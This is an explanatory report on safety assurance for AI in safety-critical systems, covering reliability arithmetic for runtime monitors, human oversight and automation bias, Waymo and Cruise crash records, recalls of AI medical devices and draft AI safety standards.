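Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours on average, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with the type of error, the rate at which errors get through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and testers could establish each of the two figures far more easily than the combined one.

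Now suppose the monitor is blind to 10 per cent of the AI's dangerous errors, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken assumption. It still misses only one in 1,000 of the rest. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is a hundred times higher and fails to reach even SIL 1. Almost all of the errors that get through belong to the type the monitor can't see.

| Monitor | Dangerous errors that get through, per hour | About one in |
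|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| Misses 1 in 1,000, whatever the error | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| Also blind to 1% of errors | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 years |
| Also blind to 10% of errors | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 months |

Testers can detect a large blind spot in a monitor fairly quickly. If the monitor misses a tenth of the AI's dangerous errors, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of catching 30 in a row. If each installation makes one such error per 1,000 hours, a hundred installations would produce 30 in under two weeks. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to catch about 3,000 errors in a row, which would take three million hours of operation at the same error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think engineers can justify only modest confidence that a component and its guard fail independently.

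For the vessel, engineers can send the valve every wrong command themselves and check that the monitor responds, without waiting for the AI to make mistakes. They can't do this for a camera, because nobody can list all the ways it might misread a scene.

The trustworthiness view also has a useful role in this calculation. If developers improve the AI until it makes a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours, the monitor that misses 10 per cent of errors lets one through about once in a million hours. Testers would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to support the AI's improved error rate, which would take four months with a hundred installations. That is feasible, but the million-hour figure holds only if the improved AI's errors are not mainly of the type the monitor can't detect.

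### What a strict monitor costs

Engineers can make a monitor miss fewer hazards by having it intervene earlier. In the vessel, they might lower the switching limit from 90 to 88°C because the sensor can be wrong by two degrees. If the reaction is most productive at 89°C, the AI can no longer run it there. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the monitor rejects every input and the network is safe but useless.

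A strict monitor also raises more false alarms. If it checks the vessel once a second and intervenes needlessly in one check out of 100,000, it makes nearly one needless intervention a day. The AI makes a dangerous error only once in six weeks, so about 36 of every 37 interventions are needless. If a stricter setting cuts the monitor's misses from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 but multiplies false alarms by ten, the vessel switches to its backup almost nine times a day. If the monitor cannot detect 10 per cent of errors at any setting, the stricter setting reduces the rate of dangerous errors getting through by less than 1 per cent.

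*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor. In the blind-spot example, the safety gain is about 9 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors an hour and the residual hazard about 1 × 10⁻⁴. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains how testers can obtain such figures in simulation. They run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

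The AI may also have to behave differently to avoid setting off the monitor. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a self-driving car correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but would trigger the emergency brake, so it must choose a worse one. Designers therefore need to develop the AI and its guards together, while keeping them different enough that they don't make the same mistakes.

According to Adelard, a simpler system with tighter limits is much easier to monitor but loses some of the benefit of using AI. Confining the AI to inputs it has already handled correctly, for example, gives up its ability to handle new ones, which is one of the main reasons to use AI. Adelard expects the greatest benefits from tasks that neither people nor conventional software can do, but these are also the hardest to check because nobody has another way to find the right answer.

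Where AI would only improve on an existing method, Adelard thinks a company could hardly justify using it if it did slightly better on some inputs but introduced serious new hazards. It sees better prospects for an AI that tunes a process within limits known to be safe. An AI that detects faults early could also help by reducing the load on other protection systems, but frequent needless shutdowns may cancel that benefit. These are one consultancy's judgements, and Adelard does not measure how much benefit a typical restriction removes. In some uses, a restriction could lead to accidents that a less restricted system would have prevented.

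### When only AI can see the danger

The vessel's monitor works because a thermometer measures the hazard directly. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example. A conventional navigation system can tell when an AI-controlled drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can then take over, without either system having to recognise anything in an image.

In a self-driving car, a conventional program can check whether the planned path would hit any pedestrian on the car's internal map of its surroundings, and engineers can verify that program thoroughly. But if the AI that builds the map misses a pedestrian, the program will approve a path even if it would hit that person.

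Perception can also fail after the sensors have detected an object. In Arizona in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce from the investigation, the radar registered her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and in the last three seconds between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the car's software never correctly predicted where she was heading.

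A cruder guard might have done better by treating anything solid as an obstacle, whatever its label. Automatic emergency brakes work roughly this way, some without AI. But they cover only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such brakes had some effect on rear-end collisions and none on side-on collisions at junctions. Braking hard for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes, also creates new dangers.

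The designers could instead give the guard its own AI and its own sensors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) mentions comparing a distance measured by lidar with one from a pair of cameras. This should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no way to show how much, because some scenes are hard to interpret and both systems may misread them. A second press camera that also relied on orange vests would miss the errors it was supposed to catch.

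Another possibility is a monitor that rejects pictures unlike those in the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines such monitors for software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. It distinguishes unfamiliar pictures from pictures that the network gets wrong, since a network may cope with an unfamiliar picture and fail on a familiar one. It therefore recommends combining monitors that look for different signs of trouble. Adelard advises against relying heavily on detecting unfamiliar inputs at present.

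Some engineers also object to the whole approach. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner complained that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, where it did not belong. The interviewees also found monitors hard to specify because they could not say how a learned model would fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby's best answer for perception is to use several layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant's ordinary control system keeps it running efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, one AI would drive, a second AI running different software would look for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would act last. Nobody would have to prove much about the second AI. It would make emergency braking rare enough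 for passengers to accept, for instance by changing lanes early to avoid a box that the first AI was going to drive over.

This arrangement is only as safe as the emergency brake, which does not prevent every kind of harm a car can cause. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the possibility of using several specialised guards, each for a narrow situation such as slow traffic or a motorway, with another assured component to choose between them, but they have not demonstrated this. For now, their approach gives a convincing safety case for the drone in its permitted airspace but not for a car on a busy street.

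Designers can sometimes change the surroundings so that a simple guard is enough. An autonomous shuttle on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists, and extra lamps can keep a camera within the lighting it was designed for. The fenced track makes the shuttle much easier to approve, but the town has to build the track, and the shuttle can no longer go wherever a bus can.

### People as the check

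Where an automatic safeguard won't work, companies usually propose having a person check the AI. The AI adviser in the control room would only make recommendations, and a trained operator would decide. The three regulators see two ways this could fail. Operators may distrust the AI and second-guess every recommendation, which wastes its benefit. Or they may come to trust it completely and stop checking, so they no longer provide a backup. Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias.

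Over-reliance on an AI adviser that is usually right is hard to avoid. Suppose the adviser makes five recommendations an hour and one of them is dangerous every 1,000 hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year will see about 8,000 recommendations, of which one or two are dangerous. If he accepts them all, he will be right 99.98 per cent of the time. Checking each one properly would take up much of his day and almost never reveal a problem.

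If an operator fails one time in ten, as HSE usually assumes, the rate of dangerous errors would fall from the adviser's 10⁻³ per hour to 10⁻⁴. If the operator accepts half of the dangerous recommendations, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴. HSE's number is a planning assumption, not a measurement of people working with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby treat automation bias as well known and cite earlier research on it, but they don't say how often reviewers miss a machine's errors.

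In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that the cabin air on earlier 737s came from the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. On the 737-400, the air came from the left. Several instruments correctly indicated a problem in the left engine, which later failed, and 47 people died when the plane crashed near Kegworth. The accident shows that trained people can overlook correct readings once they have settled on an explanation. It is not an example of automation bias, because the pilots were not following a machine's bad advice, but an AI's recommendation could supply such an explanation.

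Adelard says operators might trust an AI too much because it was reliable until conditions changed, because it did well on easy cases before meeting a hard one, or because they assume it has considered everything they can see. They may trust it too little if it raises many false alarms or makes an early mistake on a task they find simple. An explanation from the AI would help only if it were correct, and Adelard does not think current techniques provide explanations that operators can rely on.

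Companies may also want AI so they can employ fewer or less experienced operators. But Adelard expects an operator who supervises an AI to be able to do the task without it, and operators who rarely do a task lose the skill. The regulators suggest keeping minimum qualifications for these jobs, training people to recognise AI failures and adding alarms that warn when the AI's performance is doubtful. They also expect the plant to compare the AI adviser with existing standards and cover any gaps. A conventional system may be a better way to cover them than relying on the operator's vigilance.

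People are better at checking an AI's answer when they have time and an independent way to test it. If an AI proposes a design for a pipe support, engineers can run it through the same stress calculations they use for their own. Adelard notes that such an AI could be useful even if most of its designs were bad, as long as the engineers could identify a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at a design that passes a trustworthy check. They add that an AI may produce a design so unusual that the checking tools no longer apply, such as an aeroplane with different left and right sides.

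The operator could also decide first, and the AI would raise an alert if its recommendation differed. Adelard suggests this for complex or monotonous tasks in which people tend to make mistakes, with the operator keeping the final decision. If the AI fails to raise an alert when it should, the plant is no worse off than it was without the AI, unless the operators have begun to treat the absence of an alert as approval.

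## What the records of deployed systems show

Driverless cars have carried passengers in American cities for years, although Bloomfield and Rushby had no convincing safety case for one on a busy street. Doctors use hundreds of AI-enabled medical devices. In both fields, companies put products into use before anyone had settled standards for the AI in them. Records of that use show how the systems perform under their real operational profile, which testers can only approximate, but the failures in those records have already affected people.

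### Counting Waymo's crashes

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles, and the company claimed that they had been in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Waymo's own researchers also wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and reports the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

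The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The preprint, which has been submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Both totals come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The comparison excludes motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

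It was hard to count crashes the same way for both groups. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact, even a parking-gate arm touching a car, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Human drivers report much less, and more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. So the three researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They kept 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car.

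These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against Waymo. They also found that the companies' reports mentioned the police in 68 per cent of the incidents judged reportable, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the rest.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
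|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
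| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo's overall crash rate and injury rate are far below the human rates, and chance cannot explain the gap. For cyclists, 50 million miles is too little driving to show whether Waymo's rate is lower or higher than the human one. The true rate could be anywhere from 60 per cent lower to more than three times as high.

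### Whether the comparison is fair

The confidence intervals account for chance but not for differences in where and how the two groups drove. For example, Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers drove only 43 per cent of theirs there. Adjusting for the mix of cities barely changes the result. At the human crash rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer, compared with 68 per cent fewer before the adjustment.

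The gap varies between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. The San Francisco comparison is the least exact, because Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas.

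Differences between roads are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are milder whether a person or software is driving. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit for either group, so the effect of routes on the comparison is unknown.

Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could get hurt. Of those crashes, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes in which the car had occupants. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, the injury ratio would rise from 0.19 to roughly 0.26, still about a quarter of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is arguably a benefit, though empty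 taxis could cancel it by adding traffic.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Their average is a sensible baseline for judging whether Waymo's cars reduce harm, because the cars replace drivers as they are. But it is a low standard for safety, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make the cars safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey also qualifies his claim, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

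Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison published by Waymo, which covers claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than drivers in general. Against people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap. However, these were liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible, so a car that others often run into can still have few claims against it.

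Even the independent comparison relies on Waymo for its mileage and on the companies for their descriptions of crashes, some of which they had blacked out entirely. No American rule required companies to publish mileage, and only Waymo published it in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate one for its rival Cruise, which had 41 reportable crashes with no driver in the car. The good record therefore belongs to one company that chose to disclose it, and is not evidence of how safe the others are.

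*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which lets it cover all the companies that report crashes. This comparison can show which situations are relatively hard for the software, but not whether the cars are safer. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes at intersections and 60 elsewhere, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 20 and 12. Intersections account for 63 per cent of the fleet's crashes and 40 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, even though the fleet has half as many crashes there.

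Waymo's software and hardware also changed during those four years. The cars drove four-fifths of the 50 million miles in 2024, when the crash rate was 1.18 per million miles, down from 1.75 in 2023. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, because there were only 16 crashes in 2023. The ratio of 0.32 is an average over several versions of the system, so it does not show how the next version will perform.

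### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same places, they would have had about 1.1. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have no fatal crashes over that distance with probability e^(−1.1), or about one in three, so the record through 2024 does not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

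Waymo had completed 271 million miles by September 2026, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure is based on a national death rate and applies only if there are no deaths. The IIHS data give a rate of about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly double the national death rate, partly because a crash between two vehicles is counted once for each vehicle. At that rate, a fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, this would be good evidence that they are less deadly, but two would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence.

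That calculation assumes the human rate for the first four cities applies to the places Waymo has entered since. It also treats about six years of changing software as one system, which the formula for failure-free tests does not allow.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo calculates that its cars have 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Outsiders have not yet confirmed this figure on comparable mileage. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, began examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

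### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from their reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

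The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. While she was walking through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5 to 13 mph because its machine-learning software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. She stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and a human-driven Nissan hit her at 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car would have avoided her if it had braked the moment she re-entered its lane. It sent its braking command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath.

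The car moved off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping. Its collision-detection software had classified the crash as a side impact, and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of the traffic. The car dragged the woman for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software classified as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. She survived with serious injuries.

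Exponent found no failure in the hardware or software, so the parts worked as their designers intended. In the terms used for the press camera, this was a failure of validation. Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. It is usually sensible after a bump, but with a person under the car it was the most dangerous choice available. A fallback needs correct information about the situation as much as the main system does, and the Cruise car had lost track of the woman before it hit her.

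Waiting for human help would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman thinks a short wait after any collision is justified, even if the car blocks the road. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to avoid such stops because stalled Cruise cars had repeatedly held up traffic and emergency vehicles.

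### Why earlier driving had not revealed the fault

In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that the collision-detection fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide, and the company estimated it after a single event, but it may explain why test drives had not exposed the problem. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, covers about 22 million miles a year. A year of driving would have an 89 per cent chance of revealing the fault if it causes such a collision once in 10 million miles, but only a 20 per cent chance if it does so once in 100 million.

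Test drives with a human supervisor would have been even less likely to reveal the fault, because a supervisor who saw a person go under the car would have kept it still. The developers could have simulated the situation, but only if someone had thought of it first. After the crash, Cruise staff described the chain of events as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that developers' opinions about what is realistic should not replace methodical analysis. An engineer working through the states that could lead to harm might well have listed "car moves with a person underneath" without imagining the Nissan.

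A fleet's overall crash rate would hardly have exposed the fault either. In Waymo's baseline, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or worse about once every 5 million miles. Cruise's fault would add between 5 and 50 per cent of that rate. A fleet otherwise as safe as Waymo's could have the same fault and still compare very well with human drivers. Investigators found the design error by examining one crash, but they can't estimate from that crash how often this error or others will injure people.

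### What the regulators did

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, the day after the crash. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. Cruise's investigators partly attributed this to a poor internet connection. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

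On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it judged that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the remedy was a software update, which Cruise installed over the air in its supervised test cars and promised to install in the driverless ones before they returned to service.

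Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its first two crash reports to NHTSA, although more than 100 of its people, including the chief executive, already knew about it on 3 October. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a settlement under which Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise also amended four other crash reports. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

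The episode gives reason to doubt field records that rely on company reports. Regulators depended on Cruise for nearly everything they knew about the crash, and Cruise withheld the most important fact. A researcher who classified the crash from Cruise's first reports would have counted it as a single collision caused by another driver.

To make such records more reliable, Teoh and colleagues propose requiring every company to report its mileage by month and place, standardising descriptions of damage, and forbidding companies to black out whole accounts of incidents. They warn that researchers will not be able to keep reading every report as fleets grow. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required reports only for incidents above a damage threshold close to the one for human drivers, which excludes many trivial incidents.

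### What doctors' AI devices were tested on

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it in a prospective study, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may never have had a rigorous study either, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next. It found tests of whether patients fared better for only 3 of the 1,357 devices.

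More devices have some weaker clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 per cent) and no study for 218. The public documents for the other 180 did not include this information.

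Such a study often runs the device on stored records of past patients, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. It can show how often the device agrees with a known diagnosis, but not what doctors will do with the answers or whether those patients resemble the ones the device will be used on.

A diagnostic device can be much less useful for a different group of patients, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of people with a disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it. If half the patients in the developer's test have the disease, 90 per cent of the program's alarms are correct. In a clinic where 2 per cent have the disease, 1,000 patients produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is correct.

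The device often also becomes less accurate at a new hospital, as in the National Academies committee's examples. In external validation, independent researchers test a device on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. This can reveal both problems before many people depend on the device, but the results apply only to hospitals like the ones tested.

### Recalls

Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8 per cent, by August 2024. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent for devices without one, and 7.2 per cent for devices where this information was missing.

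Devices with clinical studies had a recall rate two-thirds lower than devices without them, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 3.7 per cent with a study and 4.9 per cent without one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2 to 12.7 per cent with a study and 1.6 to 16.8 per cent without, overlap almost completely. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but the data include only 43 recalls, which is too few to show an effect.

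Users and manufacturers of the recalled devices had most often reported use in a way the manufacturer did not expect (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). A device can appear in several of these categories, and a reported problem is not necessarily the reason for the recall. Still, verification alone would miss unexpected use.

The records are also incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. A device with no reports may be safe, or hardly anyone may use it, or its users may not notice when it is wrong. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, nobody files a report that day, and the doctors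 who find the tumour a year later may not trace the error back to the program.

In recall figures, a device that has examined a hundred patients also counts the same as one that has examined ten million, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate per patient, as Teoh and colleagues calculated crashes per mile. Comparing patients whose doctors did and did not use a device can be biased, because doctors may use it mainly on difficult cases, or better-equipped hospitals may be more likely to buy it. A trial that assigns patients at random removes this bias.

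Hospitals can collect some field evidence without exposing patients to a device's mistakes, much as factories could run the press camera while relying on the pressure mat. The hospital runs the program on current patients, keeps its answers from the doctors and later compares them with the confirmed diagnoses. This tests the program on the hospital's real mix of patients and scanners, but it can't show how doctors would have responded to the program's answers.

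## What the AI safety standards written so far require

Regulators who wait for AI standards expect them to make decisions easier. For the press camera, a regulator must decide whether to accept a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which neither tests nor proofs can currently support. Engineers have already published several AI safety documents and circulated drafts of others, so a regulator can check whether these would provide a way to verify that claim.

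### How engineers write a standard

A regulation is binding law and usually states what a product must achieve. A standard is a voluntary document in which experts agree on detailed requirements, test methods and good practice. The National Academies committee considers standards more flexible than regulations and quicker to update, but says neither process is fast, especially when several countries have to agree.

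The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through committees of national delegations. A committee votes on a proposal, a working group writes a draft, the delegations comment, and the group revises it until it has enough support to publish. The experts in a working group come from competing companies, regulators and universities, and they agree most easily on methods that several of them have already used. A company has little reason to support a test that nobody knows how to carry out. Most safety standards therefore describe methods that already work somewhere.

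ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) refers to a robust body of knowledge on how to avoid systematic failures (those caused by mistakes in specification or design) in conventional software. For AI, it reports only limited information on how to specify, design and verify a safe system.

### Documents for all industries

That ISO/IEC document, TR 5469, came out in January 2024. As a technical report, it offers information and contains no requirements for companies. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. At the time, the established functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and some prohibited it.

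TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by how well existing standards fit them. Some are simple enough for the existing standards to apply unchanged. If science already explains how the outputs depend on the inputs, engineers can compare the model with the known relationship. For example, they could use the gas laws to check a model that predicts the pressure in a sealed gas cylinder from its temperature. No such law relates the pixels in the press camera's image to the presence of a person, so the camera needs a different approach. For components like this, TR 5469 divides AI development into three stages. The developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them.

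The report also lists difficulties described earlier, such as the lack of a specification written in advance and the limited coverage of tests. Its possible solutions include statistical evaluation and a supervision function that, like a runtime monitor, keeps the system within safe limits. It warns that a model which keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

A technical specification, TS 22440, will turn this information into requirements. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 of the specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which will contain examples, is still some way from publication: the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

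Part 1 will include requirements on processes, methods and system architectures. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, engineers are meant to use Part 1 alongside existing functional-safety standards. For the press camera, IEC 61508 would therefore still set the target for dangerous failures per hour, and the new specification would cover how to develop the camera and how to design the system around it. The National Academies committee expects later standards for cars, machinery and process plants to build on the specification.

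### Road vehicles and autonomous products

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800), published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. It extends two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which a system is unsafe although nothing has broken. If the press camera were part of a vehicle, its failure to recognise a kneeling fitter would be a functional insufficiency.

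Under PAS 8800, developers trace unsafe outputs back to their causes and derive safety requirements from them. They analyse the safety of their datasets, test the component and the complete system, and collect data after release. They re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, and retraining leads to new validation and approval.

ISO states in the introduction to PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for the document to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for their own project. PAS 8800 discusses how numerical targets and qualitative arguments contribute to that argument, and how to choose metrics and thresholds. It does not specify how reliable a pedestrian detector must be, for example, so a manufacturer must justify its own figure. In February 2026, ISO listed proposals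 for two documents, 8800-1 on definitions and 8800-2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026), so a multi-part standard may replace PAS 8800.

UL 4600, from the American safety-testing company UL Solutions, covers autonomous products and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case that documents design decisions, risk assessments, tests and ways of reducing risk. Developers must support every claim with evidence and explain why the evidence is enough. The National Academies committee considers the standard a good example of how to build a safety case and does not mention it setting any numerical limit on failures.

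### The aviation draft

SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint AI committee in 2019. They began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to find out why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority, summarises the finding that learned models don't fit current certification, which relies on written requirements, auditable designs and source code that people can trace to a function.

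The first issue of the committee's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades software and equipment from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure would not affect safety. Applicants can use the first issue only up to level C, so they cannot use it to certify a neural network for an airliner's main flight controls. It also excludes information security and human factors.

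Within those limits, the draft takes a performance-based approach. Engineers set requirements for the whole system, and these determine the performance thresholds and how much error the model may have. Developers must then meet a list of objectives for data, training and verification, and they have to do more when a failure would be more serious.

The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, issued in June 2026, still listed it among almost 150 standards under development, and the working group's EUROCAE page gives a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue will add more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

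The table compares the documents as they stood in late 2026.

| Document | Status | Evidence | Numerical failure target for the learned component | How developers show that it is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; information only | Suggested properties and acceptance criteria for three stages of development | None | Possible methods include tests, statistical evaluation and supervision by conventional systems |
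| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Requirements on processes, methods and architectures | None in its stated scope; existing standards set the target for the safety function | Together with existing standards such as IEC 61508 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Assurance argument, dataset analysis, tests and field data | No general figure; each project justifies its own | Project-specific argument that combines measurements and reasoning |
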